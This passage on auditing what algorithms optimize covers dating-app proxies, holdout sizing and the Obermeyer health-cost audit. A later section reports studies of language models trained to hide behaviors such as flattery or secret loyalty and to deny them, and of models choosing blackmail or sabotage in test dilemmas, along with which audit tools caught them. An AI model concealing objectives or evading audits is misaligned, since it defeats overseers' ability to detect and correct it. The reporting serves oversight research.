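Wang and colleagues accept that prediction needs less justification when the stakes are low and people have a choice, as with advertisements for travel deals. A dating app is closer to that case than to detention, although Match Group owns several of the apps that members might switch to. The app can give members more choice by letting them set their own requirements and change how it ranks profiles. Cunningham and colleagues find that people seldom use such controls on content platforms, but that the settings they choose agree well with quality measures and survey answers. An agency that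 decides which families to investigate needs much more justification, because the families cannot go elsewhere and an investigation burdens them even when it finds nothing. If its predictions are poor, the agency could instead use them to decide where to offer voluntary help.

### A specification for the matching service

The matching service needs to combine several options. It can rank by the chance of a good first date, draw from a wide group of promising candidates, follow fixed rules of conduct and use a holdout to check what happens to relationships. It should write down in advance when it will abandon the proxy, because a team that has spent years raising a metric will be reluctant to give it up, as Facebook's experience with "meaningful social interactions" suggests. The figures below are invented.

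| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Target | Three years after the introduction, both people say that they are together and glad of it. |
| Ceiling | The best model reaches an R² of 0.01 on new pairs. The true ceiling may be higher. The app shows no compatibility percentages. |
| Proxy | The share of active members who have at least one good first date in a month. A date is good if both people say within two weeks that they want to meet again. Members who leave with a partner they met here count as successes for a year. |
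| Reason for the proxy | A good date is worth having in itself. In past experiments, changes that produced more good dates also produced more couples who were together a year later. |
| Known gaps | Six in ten people do not answer. First impressions favor charm. The proxy does not measure safety or anything that happens after the first date. |
| Limits on optimization | The system draws profiles at random from the top tenth of candidates who meet both people's requirements. Further good dates in the same month add nothing. |
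| Conduct | The service does not exaggerate compatibility, hold back promising candidates to keep a subscriber, or promote messages from accounts it suspects of fraud. |
| Long-term check | A random 16,000 members stay on the old version for three years. The service expects 4,000 of them to answer the final questionnaire. |
| Conditions for dropping the proxy | Good dates rise by a fifth while lasting relationships fall or do not detectably rise; fewer than a quarter of people answer about their dates; or a launch raises the proxy by changing who answers. |
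| Fallback | The system draws at random from all candidates who meet both people's requirements until the service has tested a new proxy. |

A holdout of this size can usually test the condition about lasting relationships. If relationships rose in proportion to good dates, from 10 to 12 percent, 4,000 answers from each group would give the service an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. It would therefore drop a good proxy about one time in five. A larger holdout would make that mistake rarer but would keep more members on a version that the service believes is worse.

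## How to audit what a system is optimizing

To find out what a system does, an auditor needs records of its decisions and of what happened afterward, because a written specification describes what the company wants the system to do. Five tests cover most of what an auditor can learn from these records.

| Test | Data needed | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the predictive ceiling | Dated records of what the system knew, and outcomes for a sample of cases | The company claims accuracy far above the estimate |
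| Compare the model with one variable | The same | The full model adds almost nothing |
| Compare cases with equal scores | The system's scores, and later values of the proxy and the target | Equal scores go with equal proxies but unequal targets |
| Find cases where proxy and target conflict | Forecasts of both, and the system's choices | The system mostly follows the proxy |
| Run a long-term holdout | Random assignment, and outcomes years later | The proxy rises but the target does not |

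The figures for the matching service below are again invented.

### Checking the claimed accuracy

Suppose the service advertises that its model predicts lasting relationships with an R² of 0.12. The auditor reconstructs the information the service had when it made each past introduction, trains several kinds of model on it and gets an R² no higher than 0.01. The service's claim may still be right, because the auditor's result is only a lower bound on the best achievable R² and the service may use the data better, but such a large gap needs an explanation.

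A common explanation for unexpectedly high accuracy is leakage, in which a model uses information that did not exist when the system had to decide. If the records include whether both people wanted to meet again after their first date, that answer alone gives an R² of about 0.11. When the auditor deletes every field dated after the introduction, the R² of the company's model falls to 0.01. Another common explanation is a changed target. The company may call a match "lasting" if the pair were still exchanging messages after two weeks, which is much easier to predict.

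If neither explanation fits, the company can train its model only on pairs from before 2020 and test it on pairs from early 2023, who have now reached the three-year mark. If the model still scores 0.12, the auditor's estimate of the ceiling was too low.

Luck can also make the auditor's own estimate too high. Cantrell and colleagues compared up to 340 combinations of data preparation and model type for each outcome. If an auditor tried 340 independent models with no predictive value on the same 1,000 pairs, the highest-scoring one would, by chance, have a correlation of about 0.09 with the outcome. Squared, that is 0.008, almost as high as the real 0.01. Cantrell and colleagues tested each chosen model on families they had not used to choose it. They have also left half of the sample untouched and plan to run the finished procedure on it once, after peer review.

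### Comparing the model with one variable

Suppose the best single predictor of whether a relationship lasts is the age difference between the two people, with an R² of 0.008, and the service's full model has an R² of 0.010. Under the normal model, 14.7 percent of the pairs in the top tenth as ranked by the age-difference prediction would last, compared with 15.3 percent of those in the top tenth as ranked by the full model. All the additional data and computation would therefore increase the share of pairs that last by 0.6 percentage points.

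Even that gap could be noise. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that when researchers resampled the test data from the Fragile Families Challenge, the top model for grades changed more than half the time. In Cantrell and colleagues' study, the one-variable model was among the candidates, but the chosen model did worse than it for 31 percent of outcomes. A baseline can also be too weak, as it was for teenagers' height, so the auditor should add another obvious variable to it before concluding that the full model has found a complicated pattern.

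The same method works on the ranking score. If the number of likes a candidate received last month explains 80 percent of the variance in scores, the model is ranking candidates mostly by recent likes.

### Comparing cases with equal scores

When lasting relationships are hard to predict, comparing the score's correlations with relationships and with messages does not reveal which one the system is optimizing. Suppose the score is the best possible forecast of lasting relationships, but the ceiling on R² is 0.01. Its correlation with relationships is then only 0.10. If the ceiling for messages is 0.25 and the best forecasts of the two outcomes correlate at 0.5, the score's correlation with messages is 0.25. The score would therefore appear to be optimized for messages even though it is the best forecast of relationships. Controlling for actual relationships does not solve the problem, because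 whether a particular pair lasts is mostly noise.

A better test compares groups of pairs with the same score. In the earlier example, each standard deviation of shared interests added 3 messages and 4 percentage points to a pair's chance of lasting. Each standard deviation of liking to chat added 4 messages but cost 1.5 points. A service that ranks by predicted messages would give these two groups the same score:

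| Shared interests | Liking to chat | Messages above average | Pairs that last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD above average | 0.5 SD above average | 5 | 13% |
| 1 SD below average | 2 SDs above average | 5 | 3% |

The groups have equal scores and exchange messages equally, but their relationships last at different rates, so the score tracks messages. If it tracked relationships, pairs with equal scores would last equally often and differ in messages. The auditor would need outcomes for only about 115 pairs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in how often relationships last. The equal messaging is needed to identify the proxy, because a poor forecast of relationships would also produce that difference.

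To measure the popularity component of the score, the auditor needs the scores of the same candidates for many similar members. A tiny example shows the calculation:

| | Ben | Carl | Eli | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for Ana | 12 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Score for Ruth | 11 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Ben scores 3 points above one woman's average and 2 above the other's, Carl scores 0 and 1 below, and Eli scores 3 and 1 below. The squares of these six differences add up to 24. The men's average differences are 2.5, −0.5 and −2, and their squares, counted once for each woman, add up to 21. Popularity therefore accounts for 21/24, or 88 percent, of the variation within the women's lists. In the speed-dating data, it accounted for only about two-fifths of the variation in actual desire between candidates, excluding measurement error. A score that depends so much on popularity may still be the best available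 forecast if compatibility is unpredictable.

### Finding cases where proxy and target conflict

The auditor should look for choices like Ana's, where Ben would bring more messages but Carl would offer a better chance of a lasting relationship. When the candidate with more predicted messages is also the better match, the auditor can't tell what the system is optimizing from its choice.

Suppose the auditor finds 1,000 such choices, and the system ranks the candidate with more predicted messages first in 870 of them. The auditor has to allow for errors in its own forecasts. If it correctly identifies the better match only 60 percent of the time, even a system that always chose the better match would seem to favor messages in about 400 cases. The observed 870 is far above that, but 420 would be no evidence against the system.

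An auditor who can run the system can change one input at a time and compare the outputs. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe this method in an essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. An auditor could send doctors two patient profiles that differ only in a name suggesting the patient's ethnicity, and compare the recommended treatments. Kusner and Loftus warn that few traits are as easy to change as a name, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination. The auditor of a matching service could triple the number of messages a candidate usually sends and see how far the candidate rises in the ranking. Some rise is legitimate if people who write more also form more lasting relationships.

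### How large a holdout must be

The size of a long-term holdout depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, the share of people who answer, and the size of the comparison group. If the auditor has ten times as many answers from people on the new version as from the holdout, the holdout can be 45 percent smaller than it would have to be with equal groups. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 percent, it needs roughly these numbers:

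| Share with a lasting relationship rises to | Answers per group, equal groups | Answers from holdout, other group ten times larger | Members in that holdout if a quarter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 59,000 | 32,000 | 130,000 |
| 11% | 15,000 | 8,300 | 33,000 |
| 12% | 3,900 | 2,150 | 8,600 |

The matching service expects 4,000 answers from its holdout. If it compared them with 40,000 answers from everyone else, its chance of missing a rise to 12 percent would fall from about 20 percent to about 3 percent, and it wouldn't have to keep any more people on the old version.

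The auditor should check that the two groups were similar at the start and answered the final survey at similar rates. The auditor also has to arrange the holdout in advance, because nobody can create one after every member has the new version.

### A completed audit: health cost and health need

American health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programs that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, these tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used. The researchers had its inputs, scores and training objective, and the medical and cost records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The health system automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the program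 and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The target was health need, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Race was not among its inputs. Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with similar scores:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
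| Costs in the next year at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Costs in the next year in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Patients with similar scores had similar costs but unequal health, so the score tracked cost, the proxy, rather than health. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients, which the researchers attribute to barriers to care, lower trust in doctors and discrimination. An accurate forecast of costs therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Diagnoses are also an imperfect measure of health, since people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

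To see how much this affected the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the share of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They then trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table shows what share of all costs and chronic conditions belonged to the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores, and how many of those patients were Black:

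| Training label | Share of costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on costs did reasonably well on ordinary measures of accuracy, even at finding sick patients, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily have missed the problem. Doctors' judgment corrected little of it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3 percent, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 26.9 percent.

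According to the end of the article, which Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Training on a combination of predicted health and predicted costs reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The same data predicted chronic conditions about as well as they predicted costs, so low predictability does not explain this failure. The developers chose costs because insurers already record them and because the program was partly meant to save money. The audit had no holdout, so it showed that a different label would select sicker patients, but not that those patients would benefit more from the program. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, but the researchers did not test this.

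### Language models with hidden objectives

A developer knows which objective it used to train a language model, but the model may have learned something else. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behavior they had trained on beforehand.

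*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an automated auditor can discover a model's hidden behavior. The researchers produced 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, deferring to them or being secretly loyal to a country. They then trained each version not to admit to its behavior. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version and made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

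The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. The agent succeeded in 53.2 percent of runs with a tool based on a technique that Samuel Marks and colleagues used in 2025. This tool has the target write the user's next message, which may reveal things the target avoids saying as an assistant. Tools that examine a model's internal activity were less useful.

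Success also depended on how the target model learned its behavior. With the best tool, the agent identified more than 80 percent of the behaviors that models learned from documents describing them. The tools helped much less with models that learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models also received the stronger training against confessing.

The agent reliably found flattery and emotional bonding through conversation alone, because they showed up in ordinary answers. This is encouraging for anyone checking whether a model seeks approval or engagement. Deference to users was harder to find. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 runs through conversation alone, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read summaries of longer test conversations.

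A clean result from such an audit is only moderately reassuring. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a method that detects 58 percent of hidden objectives and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Real methods also raise false alarms, and AuditBench does not show how often, because every model in it had something to find. Newer auditing agents may do better than Haiku 4.5, though they may also have to audit models that are better at concealment.

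A test also loses much of its value once developers train on cases like it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional dilemmas in which a model can achieve its assigned goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4:

| Additional training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehavior on the test |
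|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behavior and ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. The model trained to give advice did best on an earlier version of those audits, although its training data resembled the test much less. Two models can therefore have the same excellent test score but behave differently elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

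Freiesleben and Zezulka give the general rule that test data should be independent of the model. An auditor should therefore keep some tests secret and ask what the developer trained on. For the matching service, this means judging the ranking partly by survey questions that its engineers have never used as a metric.

### What an audit can rule out

No audit can certify that a system achieves an unmeasurable target. If the target is a good life, the auditor has to use a stand-in, such as a life satisfaction questionnaire, and a system that optimized the questionnaire would pass. Freiesleben and Zezulka draw on psychological testing to describe two ways such a measure can fail. It can leave out part of what it should measure, such as whether a contented person's partner is deceiving them, or it can be affected by something irrelevant, such as the person's mood that morning.

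Even if a score correlates positively with a stand-in, and the stand-in with the target, the score can still correlate negatively with the target. A positive correlation between score and target is guaranteed only if the squares of the other two correlations add up to more than 1. If the score correlates at 0.45 with the stand-in, this requires the stand-in to correlate at more than 0.89 with the target. If the score correlates at 0.17, the stand-in must correlate at more than 0.98. The less predictable an outcome is, the less an auditor can conclude from a system's success at predicting a stand-in.

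An audit can still rule out many specific failures. It can show that an accuracy claim depends on leaked data, or that a score does not simply follow messages. It can also limit how large a measurable harm could be. If 4,000 people in each group of a holdout respond and equal shares report lasting relationships, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so the auditor can rule out a loss larger than that but not one of half a point. Using several measures with different weaknesses also makes it harder for a system to do well on all of them while failing at the target.

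### What outside auditors can see

Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a hospital that used the algorithm and contacted the algorithm's manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. People who want to audit a social media feed usually depend on the platform or the law for access.

The European Union's Digital Services Act has its strictest rules for platforms and search engines that at least 10 percent of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. In *Digital Services Act*, Peers (2026) reports that the European Commission added ChatGPT (as a search engine), Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox to the list of these services in August 2026. Peers mentions no dating app on the list, and smaller platforms have fewer duties.

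The largest services have to publish risk assessments and independent audit reports every year, covering systemic risks such as illegal content and harm to children. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls these documents legalistic and often hard to understand, and describes a searchable public library of them. An auditor could learn from the reports which safeguards a platform says it has, but would need other data to test what its ranking score tracks.

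Article 40 of the DSA goes further and requires the largest services to give researchers access to data. In a lecture reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), Katrin Weller of the German institute GESIS called this helpful but not a perfect solution. The access is for vetted researchers who study systemic risks, and it may be hard to argue that short-lived relationships pose such a risk.

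Another problem is that neither the DSA nor the more detailed rules for Article 40 define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering only aggregated, anonymized and predefined datasets. Aggregated data would not let an auditor compare cases with equal scores, because that requires the score, the proxy and the outcome for each case.

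Social media data has become harder for researchers to access in other ways too. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) notes that Twitter ended free access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, a year later. Meta has since agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers. Boutopoulou, who works for a British taskforce on data access, asks who will be able to independently check whether such measures work.

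Existing data would not fully answer that question. If every American teenager gets the time limits at once, researchers will have no randomly chosen group without them and will have to rely on weaker comparisons, such as with teenagers in other countries or in earlier years. A court or regulator could avoid this by requiring the company to introduce the limits for randomly chosen groups at different times and to give researchers the results.
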